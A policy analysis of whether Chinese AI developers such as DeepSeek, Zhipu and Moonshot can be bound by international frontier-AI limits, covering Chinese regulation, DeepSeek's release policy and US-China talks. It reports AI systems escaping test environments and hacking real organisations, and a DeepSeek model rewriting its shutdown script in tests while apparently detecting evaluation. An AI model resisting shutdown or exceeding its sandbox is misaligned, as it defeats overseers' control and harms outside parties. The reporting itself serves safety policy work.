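# Whether Chinese AI developers can be brought into international limits on frontier AI, and what leverage the West has over them

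## China's AI developers and what it would mean to limit them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Companies in the United States and China do nearly all of that work. A limit on frontier AI is a rule, binding or voluntary, on how those companies train, test, release or use their models. A common objection to American proposals for such limits is that a rule binding only American laboratories would leave Chinese ones free to catch up. As of early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments have a dialogue on AI and have agreed to set up a channel for discussing serious incidents, but they have not agreed on any limit on what either country's companies may develop.

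### The incidents of July 2026

The question became urgent in July 2026, when two American laboratories disclosed that their models had attacked outside computer systems. OpenAI was the first to disclose an attack. A system it had trained to probe for software weaknesses escaped human control and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Some observers called the incident a "warning shot".

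Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, then reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three more cases. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a fairly full account in *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection on, and the models entered the systems of three real organisations, treating them as part of the exercise. They got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. Two of the organisations did not know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm.

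These are mild cases of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Anthropic's models were attempting their assigned task against the wrong targets, and a human mistake had let them out. But any laboratory that tests hacking skills could make the same mistake, whether it is in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

By September the debate had moved to how fast AI should be developed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him (Lim and Wen, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, 2026). President Trump called the extinction warnings a "hoax" and said that slowing down would help China. Amodei's proposal is a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In his essay, he conceded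 that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (quoted in ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026), but he also asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China.

### The developers

Seven Chinese companies come up again and again in this debate.

| Developer | Main AI products | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (Hangzhou) | Language models, including R1 and V4 Pro | High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of |
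| Moonshot AI (Beijing) | The Kimi language models | Venture capital, with Alibaba an early backer |
| MiniMax (Shanghai) | Language models and the Hailuo video generator | Venture capital, then a Hong Kong share listing in January 2026 |
| Zhipu AI, or Z.ai abroad (Beijing) | The GLM language models | Venture and state-linked funds, then a Hong Kong listing in January 2026 |
| Alibaba (Hangzhou) | The Qwen language models | Online retail and cloud computing |
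| ByteDance (Beijing) | The Doubao chatbot and Seedance video generator | Advertising on Douyin and TikTok |
| Kuaishou (Beijing) | The Kling video generator | Its short-video app |

China's AI start-ups have little money by American standards, and American companies outspend even the Chinese giants. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The United States also leads in compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI. It has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, while China has received about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* for the research group Epoch AI.

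Chinese laboratories have responded by getting more out of each chip. Chan describes their heavy use of "mixture-of-experts" designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. They have also used distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American companies accuse several Chinese laboratories of secretly distilling their models on a large scale. Chan considers the accusation serious but does not think it fully explains Chinese progress, since the same laboratories publish original methods that American researchers recognise as real advances.

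How a Chinese developer is funded affects how much leverage foreign governments have over it. A company funded by a Chinese hedge fund has little abroad for them to threaten, while ByteDance has a great deal because of TikTok.

### Open-weight models and hosted services

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called its parameters or weights. DeepSeek usually publishes this file when it finishes a model, which makes the model "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download, run and alter it. Microsoft has added DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud catalogue. People often call such models "open source", but Lim and Wen point out that the term strictly also requires the code and the training data.

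Kuaishou keeps the weights of its video model, Kling, and offers it as a hosted service, so users send their requests to Kuaishou's servers. Kuaishou can refuse a request, ban a user or withdraw the model, and a government with power over Kuaishou can order it to do any of these. These measures don't work on published weights, because other people already have copies on their own machines and can remove the safeguards.

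Most American frontier models are hosted services and most leading Chinese language models are open-weight, but a model can be both. Moonshot began hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on October 23, 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released them on schedule. During those twelve days, anyone with authority over Moonshot could still have stopped the release of the weights.

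DeepSeek, too, sells access to its models on its own servers, and its prices are low. V4 Pro cost $3.96 per million tokens of output this autumn (a token is a word or a piece of one), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20. These prices come from *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

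The gap is usually expressed in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3, 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi scored 337 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The first closed model to score as high was Claude Fable 5.1, from the start of September, and Raschka measured the gap from then. The leader on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

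A lag counted this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and would have been 52 if Raschka had started counting from the hosted launch in October.

In cybersecurity the gap looks about twice as long. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, based on scores given by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

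The two figures differ partly because they measure different skills and cover different models. A developer can be closer to the frontier on general tasks than on hacking. Epoch made its comparison before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public, so its figure may already be out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs its own tests, found a cyber gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives separate results for short and long tests. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

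Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune a model to a test it has seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune to benchmarks more aggressively. All of these comparisons also omit any models that American laboratories have built but not released.

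So three months is probably the low end. The figure also covers only open-weight models. It can stand in for China only because Chinese companies make the best ones, and a hosted Chinese model could be ahead of Kimi without being counted. The lag matters for a limit because it is roughly how long American laboratories could stop before Chinese ones caught up, which would take only months if the Chinese kept their recent pace. The main uncertainty is how much of that pace depends on learning from American models.

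### Four things a limit could restrict

People who call for "limits on AI" can mean very different rules, and Chinese developers would find some much easier to accept than others.

**The size of training runs.** A cap would forbid training any model with more than a set amount of compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb puts the total for a language model at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of text needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act of 2024 presumed that a model posed systemic risk. Large runs need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so a cap is probably the easiest of the four limits to check from outside. Its weakness is that it limits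 compute rather than capabilities, so a cap that held capabilities down in 2026 would hold them down less each year as developers learned to do more with the same compute. Mixture-of-experts designs lower N, distillation gets more out of the same training, and Chinese laboratories are very good at both.

**AI-run AI research.** This limit would restrict how far developers may let AI systems design, run and judge the experiments that produce the next model. It is meant to keep improvements from coming faster than people can check them. Outsiders would struggle to detect violations, because the work happens on a company's own servers and looks much like other computing. Chinese developers may have less to give up for now. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as data analysis and research design, none met its standards reliably, and the open-weight models struggled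 even with the well-defined tasks. This evidence is indirect, since Epoch's staff do not build frontier models.

**The release of dangerous models.** A limit on release would let a developer build a dangerous model but not make it available to everyone. Anthropic voluntarily restricted access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. Only trusted defenders could use it, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic's restraint gave them only about five months before Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks, for anyone to download. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives this account from Anthropic's side, and Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but Epoch's scores of 165 for Mythos Preview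 and 160 for GLM-5.3 support it.

**Particular uses.** A rule can forbid certain uses of a model, such as breaking into computers or faking a video of a real person, without restricting the model itself. Kuaishou can enforce such a rule on Kling because every request passes through its servers, but DeepSeek cannot enforce one on copies of V4 Pro that people run on their own hardware. Rules on use burden developers the least, so they are the easiest to agree on, but they also do the least to prevent loss of control. In Anthropic's July incidents, the use was a safety test, which no list of forbidden uses would have included.

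### Who could accept a limit

A company can voluntarily limit the release of its own models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it can later change its mind. Chinese start-ups have a particular reason to refuse such a limit, because they win users from richer rivals by giving away their model weights. Moonshot, for example, would lose its best means of competing. Chan notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

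The Chinese state could impose limits on every AI developer in its territory at once, without anyone else's consent. It might restrict some uses of AI for its own reasons. But it would make much less sense for Beijing to cap the size of training runs while American companies carried on, since China is behind.

That leaves an agreement between the two governments, in which each restrains its own companies because the other does. A treaty could in principle cover all four kinds of limit, but both leaders would have to want it, and each side would need a way to verify that the other was complying. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press in September that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that Trump and Xi Jinping could do something useful just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

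### Who "the West" is

The West's leverage is spread across several actors, but the US government has the most. It decides which advanced American chips may go to China through export controls, the rules that forbid or license sales of technology abroad. It also has jurisdiction over the companies that make the strongest models. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, already restrict access in China themselves.

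The European Union has few advanced AI chips to withhold, but it sets the conditions for selling AI services to its roughly 450 million people. Kuaishou wants to sell Kling to them. The Netherlands matters because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy those machines and, as Chan explains, have to make advanced chips with older equipment, with more waste and at higher cost. Japan has other important toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron and Nikon. The Dutch and Japanese governments license their own exports, so Washington has to persuade or pressure them.

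Interests diverge even within the United States. In October 2026 a US government notice disclosed an order for civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Tao reports that in the same month Amazon made Zhipu's GLM-5.3 generally available to its cloud customers. A threat to shut Chinese models out of the American market would now also threaten Amazon and Microsoft.

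## How Beijing and the companies themselves restrict Chinese AI

The Chinese government can already make a developer such as Moonshot or Kuaishou withdraw a product, and it uses that power mainly to control what AI systems tell the Chinese public. The agency in charge is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also runs the country's online censorship. Its rules include little on dangerous capabilities such as hacking. The companies have also made their own safety promises, the most detailed of which DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026.

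### Launching a public model in China

The central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that build a model but do not offer it to the public there. DeepSeek can therefore train a model, test it and use it for its own research without asking the CAC for permission.

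To open the model to the public, the company has to take these steps:

1. Check the training data. Under a technical standard from 2024, reviewers read at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.
2. Assess the model's answers. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid everything that touches on politics.
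3. File with the regulator. The company sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there question the model themselves, and the national CAC makes the decision. The company also enters its algorithm in a register that the CAC has kept since 2022.
4. Label the output. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible or audible label and a hidden marker in the file. DeepSeek applies both, as Android Headlines reported. (Kling's foreign customers come under other labelling rules.)
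5. Police the service after launch. The company must stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent more of it and report it to the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and, in serious cases, suspend it.

Step 3 is called a filing but works much like a licence. The CAC had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. A business that builds an app on a cleared model only has to register the app locally.

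Nearly all of this concerns content. The 2024 standard, which became a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks. The first eight are breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. The rest cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None of the 31 is about a model's ability to break into a network or help someone make a pathogen. One passage tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological and chemical weapons, but the standard sets no test or pass mark for these dangers.

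A model that is very good at hacking could therefore pass every step, while one with no dangerous abilities could fail because of what it says about the Communist Party.

Companies have some influence over the technical details. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Kuaishou are among the drafters of a generative AI safety standard translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba have also publicly criticised the filing process as fast-growing but opaque, and warned that exemptions for open-source AI could be risky without proper monitoring, according to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight*. The CAC wrote the Interim Measures for services, and a downloadable file of weights is arguably not a service. The filing process is therefore weakest for open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

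### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The CAC has begun to address the dangers that its filing tests leave out, so far through guidance. On September 14, 2026, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The CAC guided the work, and one of its technical centres helped write the framework, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

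The three versions show how official thinking has changed in two years. Version 1.0, from 2024, was more like a "declaration" of goals and principles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. It treated loss of control as an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware. Version 2.0, from September 2025, gave more attention to loss of control and to the misuse of open-source models. Version 3.0 covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that upgrades itself (The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026)). Dario Amodei gives much the same dangers as reasons for slowing down. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

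Version 3.0 also puts more weight on grading risks and matching safeguards to the grade. It covers a model's whole life, from the data and supply chain to its withdrawal from use. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state media outlet 央广网, quotes an expert who described three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's guardrails.

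The framework is not legally binding, so a company could ignore its advice on self-improving AI without breaking the law. It may still matter later, because Chinese regulators often try out an idea in guidance before they write it into a standard or a rule. Alibaba, Huawei and the main government-linked technical institutes contributed to version 2.0, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that it could serve as a foundation for future policy.

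### The state of Chinese AI legislation

China has no general AI law like the EU's. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. Regulators instead write rules for one problem at a time. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach iterative and sees a shift in 2026 from regulating AI's output to regulating its actions (The News International). An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that calls for ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not specify which models need testing or what test result would stop a model. In September the foreign ministry again said that China was working to improve its laws against the misuse of AI (Zhang 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*).

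The trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, do cover research. An organisation whose AI research touches on sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including models that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. In principle, this gives the state a way to stop a project before launch, which the filing rules do not. But the measures come from the tradition of medical research ethics, and "sensitive areas" can be interpreted in many ways.

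### The pledges of 2024

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China. Each company promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. As written, this is the strongest promise any Chinese developer has made, because it covers development, while most later Chinese promises cover only release.

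Zhipu does not seem to have kept to the timetable. METR, an American research group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and none is from mainland China. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared five American companies' frameworks with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but had none to compare for Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A companion table on who decides whether to release or stop a model, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), has the same gap.

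Other companies also disappointed on safety, but Zhipu's case shows how little a signed commitment can mean when nobody enforces it. In January 2025, a month before the deadline, the US government put Zhipu on its export blacklist. It is unclear whether this had anything to do with the missing framework.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, made a broader pledge through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their own models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and do research on frontier safety. These promises overlap a good deal with the Seoul commitments. The largest difference is that the Chinese text has no promise to abandon a model whose risks a company cannot contain.

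The Carnegie Endowment (2025) hoped that an industry consensus could be an informal route to international rules. But the Chinese pledge was closely tied to the government as well as to industry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, hosts the alliance. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT has a central role in standards, safety evaluations and company commitments.

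The first detailed Chinese frameworks for frontier risks came from outside the big companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. The laboratory also tests models under the framework, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The laboratory can show that a model has come close to a line, but it has no authority to stop Alibaba or Moonshot from releasing the model.

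### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek has now adopted some of this thinking. The fullest account of its 12-page policy summary is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, its testers ask what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, then whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

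DeepSeek then gives the model a tier in each of the four areas by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | After an analysis of how close the model comes to a red line, with safeguards in place (preferably ones that still work after release) and the ethics committee's approval |
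| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Only if the analysis finds a safety margin short of the red line, which DeepSeek must record internally, and the ethics committee approves |

DeepSeek must approve a model's weights for release separately from the hosted service. A downloaded copy lacks the safety filters on DeepSeek's servers, so DeepSeek says it will remove those filters when it tests every model it plans to publish (刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It can then pause, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

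DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. So some of the people who vote on a release will have built the model or be responsible for selling it. However, DeepSeek says it keeps its safety-testing teams independent of the teams that manage releases.

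The main weakness is that a model's tier depends on what competitors have released. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight model, making it L2 in that area. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and the extra conditions no longer apply, though the model is just as dangerous as before. This is reasonable in that one more copy of a capability everyone can already download adds little risk, but if every company reasoned this way, the least cautious one would set the standard for all of them. DeepSeek's general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk would still apply, though DeepSeek alone decides what is unacceptable.

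Outsiders will also find it hard to check the decisions that matter most. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish the full safety-margin analysis for its strongest models (ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)). It does promise a statement with every model that lists the risks it assessed, summarises the test results and gives its reasons for the release. That would be a real improvement on its past practice.

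The conditions in the table apply only to publishing weights. They would let DeepSeek keep training a model that had reached L3 and keep using it in its own research. The policy is a voluntary version of one of the four kinds of limit that a treaty might contain, the limit on releasing dangerous models.

### What outside tests have found

DeepSeek had a poor record on safety and transparency before this autumn. In September 2025 it had reportedly completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing the results, according to Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. They linked such secrecy to Beijing's caution, which encourages companies to keep information about risks confidential. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company zero for explaining how it acquires training data. In July 2026,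 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave it a failing grade.

xAI in the United States and Mistral in France also failed, and Mistral came last. The index concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". These results count against the claim that Chinese laboratories are uniquely careless.

In late November, DeepSeek for the first time let outside testers publish their findings on one of its models. It paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia designed and ran the tests, the fee did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no veto. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI, and found its dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested. The model could, for instance, help a user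 find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

Its safeguards were weaker than that result might suggest. Determined attempts to get around them cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In tests of whether the model would interfere with its own shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The 40% figure is more relevant to anyone who downloads the weights. Concordia advises caution with these numbers because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested.

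If Concordia is right about V4 Pro's capabilities, the model would be L1 in every area under the new policy, and DeepSeek could publish it under the standard procedure. The policy has not yet stopped a release. Its first real test will come when DeepSeek has a model that outperforms other open-weight models in one of the four areas and a rival is about to publish.

Other companies have taken similar steps but given less detail about them. MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model in December, and Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions against misuse (Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*).

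### Whether Beijing can halt any laboratory at will

Americans debating AI policy often assume that Xi Jinping could stop Chinese AI with a single order, and there is a lot of evidence to support this. The CAC can refuse or suspend a public service, and the party-state can also use pressure outside AI law that no AI start-up could withstand. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the CAC removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores within days of its New York listing, and a year later fined it about 8 billion yuan.

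But officials can stop a dangerous project only if they know about it. Chinese rules apply mostly at launch, and the required testing mostly covers content. The testing gaps that Wang Zhiwei described are in the CAC's own field. Britain and the United States have government institutes that test frontier models. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions and was not set up to do such testing when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined it in June 2025. A laboratory could therefore run a model with alarming abilities on its own servers for months before any official understood what it was. Beijing also cannot recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

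A halt would also be expensive. The current Five-Year Plan makes spreading AI through the economy one of its main strategies, and local governments attract AI companies with funding and cheap rent. Officials whose careers depend on a local company's success have little reason to look for problems with it.

Experts disagree about how well Beijing would handle an AI emergency. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thinks Beijing's central control over infrastructure and business may leave it better placed than Washington to respond. Leia Wang doubts that either government is ready for a loss of control over AI. Both could be right. Beijing could very probably shut down a laboratory once it had decided to, and faster than an American president could, but it is much less likely to notice in time that a shutdown is needed. It would have to build much of the capacity to check on its own companies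 before it could keep a treaty.

### Whether foreign persuasion can work without Beijing

Some people in the West hope to bypass the Chinese government and persuade the companies directly. The best evidence that this is possible is that Zhipu signed the companies' text in Seoul, even though China did not sign the statement that 27 other countries and the EU adopted at the same summit. Zhipu apparently was not punished for signing. But it did not produce a framework on time, so persuasion achieved little beyond the signature.

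DeepSeek's policy is harder to interpret because it has both foreign and Chinese sources. DeepSeek seems to have read the EU's code of practice closely. Its policy lists almost exactly the same four risks, uses the same term, "systemic risk", and also allows for a safety margin. The EU published the code as a way for companies to comply with the AI Act, and hoped it would become "a starting point for global standards", in the words of its chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the policy's red-line categories refer to the Chinese framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, and its ethics committee must have at least seven members, the same minimum as in the Chinese state's ethics rules.

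DeepSeek published the policy less than three months after Framework 3.0, but also within days of a new round of safety announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the timing doesn't show which prompted it. There is a precedent for Beijing's influence. Chow noted in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that DeepSeek's earlier disclosure about its training data and the risks of misuse came as the government was tightening oversight of the industry.

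Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, whom Ma quotes in the state newspaper Global Times, praised the companies' new restrictions as "self-initiated". State media would be unlikely to print that if Beijing objected to the restrictions. Foreign ideas can clearly enter a Chinese company's policy when the government does not object, but nobody has yet shown that they can do so against its wishes. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanges with the United States on testing methods and incident reports, but says that China would refuse to be "folded passively" into compliance rules that Washington defines alone (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

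Whether a Chinese company would agree to limits also depends on what foreigners ask for. Better testing and a delay in publishing weights would do DeepSeek fairly little harm, and would help it sell to cautious customers abroad. A pause in training would harm it far more, and would let Moonshot and Alibaba overtake it at home. It would also set back a technology that Su calls a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. A company that agreed to a pause at a foreigner's request would, in practice, need Beijing's permission.

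## What Beijing wants and what the talks have produced

China's leaders say that AI must stay under human control and that they are willing to discuss common rules with the United States, but they have not offered to slow down their own companies. The two governments have talked about AI on and off since May 2024. They have agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons and a plan for an incident channel, and the US Treasury Secretary has described an understanding about military AI. None of this limits what DeepSeek or OpenAI may build.

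### What Chinese leaders have said

Xi Jinping regularly says that AI should be "always under human control". He said it again in the summer of 2026 at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promoted. The speech got more attention for its praise of openness, which most observers took to mean China's open-weight models. But Xi also asked for more awareness of risk, and some experts thought he was hinting at future restrictions on open-weight releases, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party.

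Xi used the phrase again at the White House on September 24. He said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good (The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026)). A month later his foreign minister, Wang Yi, said much the same and added that the two sides should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", though he gave no example of such a rule (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

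"Human control" is easy to agree on partly because it is vague. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many different ways. A government that checks chatbots for breaches of "core socialist values" may have something broader in mind than an engineer who wants to be able to switch off a model.

Beijing also wants many countries to take part. It formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a July conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). The Center for American Progress calls the new organization Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's international initiative on AI supply chains. But it can't be only a response to Pax Silica, because Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, before Pax Silica existed.

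Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on November 16 that nobody should form closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI, when asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Washington would therefore probably reject a limit run by a large international body, and Beijing would distrust one that the United States had first settled with its allies. A bilateral deal is the format that both governments have shown they will at least discuss.

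Beijing has been cooler about American calls for a slowdown. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing says it takes safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. The objection is reasonable, because if both sides stopped today, American laboratories would keep their lead for as long as the pause lasted. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown probably added to Beijing's reluctance, since it also warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead.

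But Beijing has a selfish reason to talk. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party cares most about staying in power, and that a rogue AI causing chaos in China would threaten its rule. The party probably thinks it has its own laboratories under control, so it would worry more about an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors. This is the center's guess about the party's thinking. If it is right, Beijing would gain from limits on American companies even if it had to accept limits on Chinese ones too.

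### The two conditions from state television

Around the start of September 2026, while G20 ministers were meeting in North Carolina, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post on the coming AI talks. Many observers took it as a signal of Beijing's terms. The Center for American Progress quotes the post's two conditions from a translation.

The first was that the two sides distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "what is merely technological competition". Beijing regards American chip controls as an attempt to hold back its companies, and it doesn't want AI safety to become another reason for such controls. The distinction is clear when an AI system attacks a power grid or a Chinese chatbot undercuts an American one on price, but many disputes involve both security and competition. When Zhipu published GLM-5.3, it was competing for users and also giving anyone who wanted it the ability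 to build complete cyberattacks.

In September both governments mostly kept the two subjects apart. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls were not on the agenda. Beijing took part even though three US agencies had just accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. By November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was mixing the two subjects again, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

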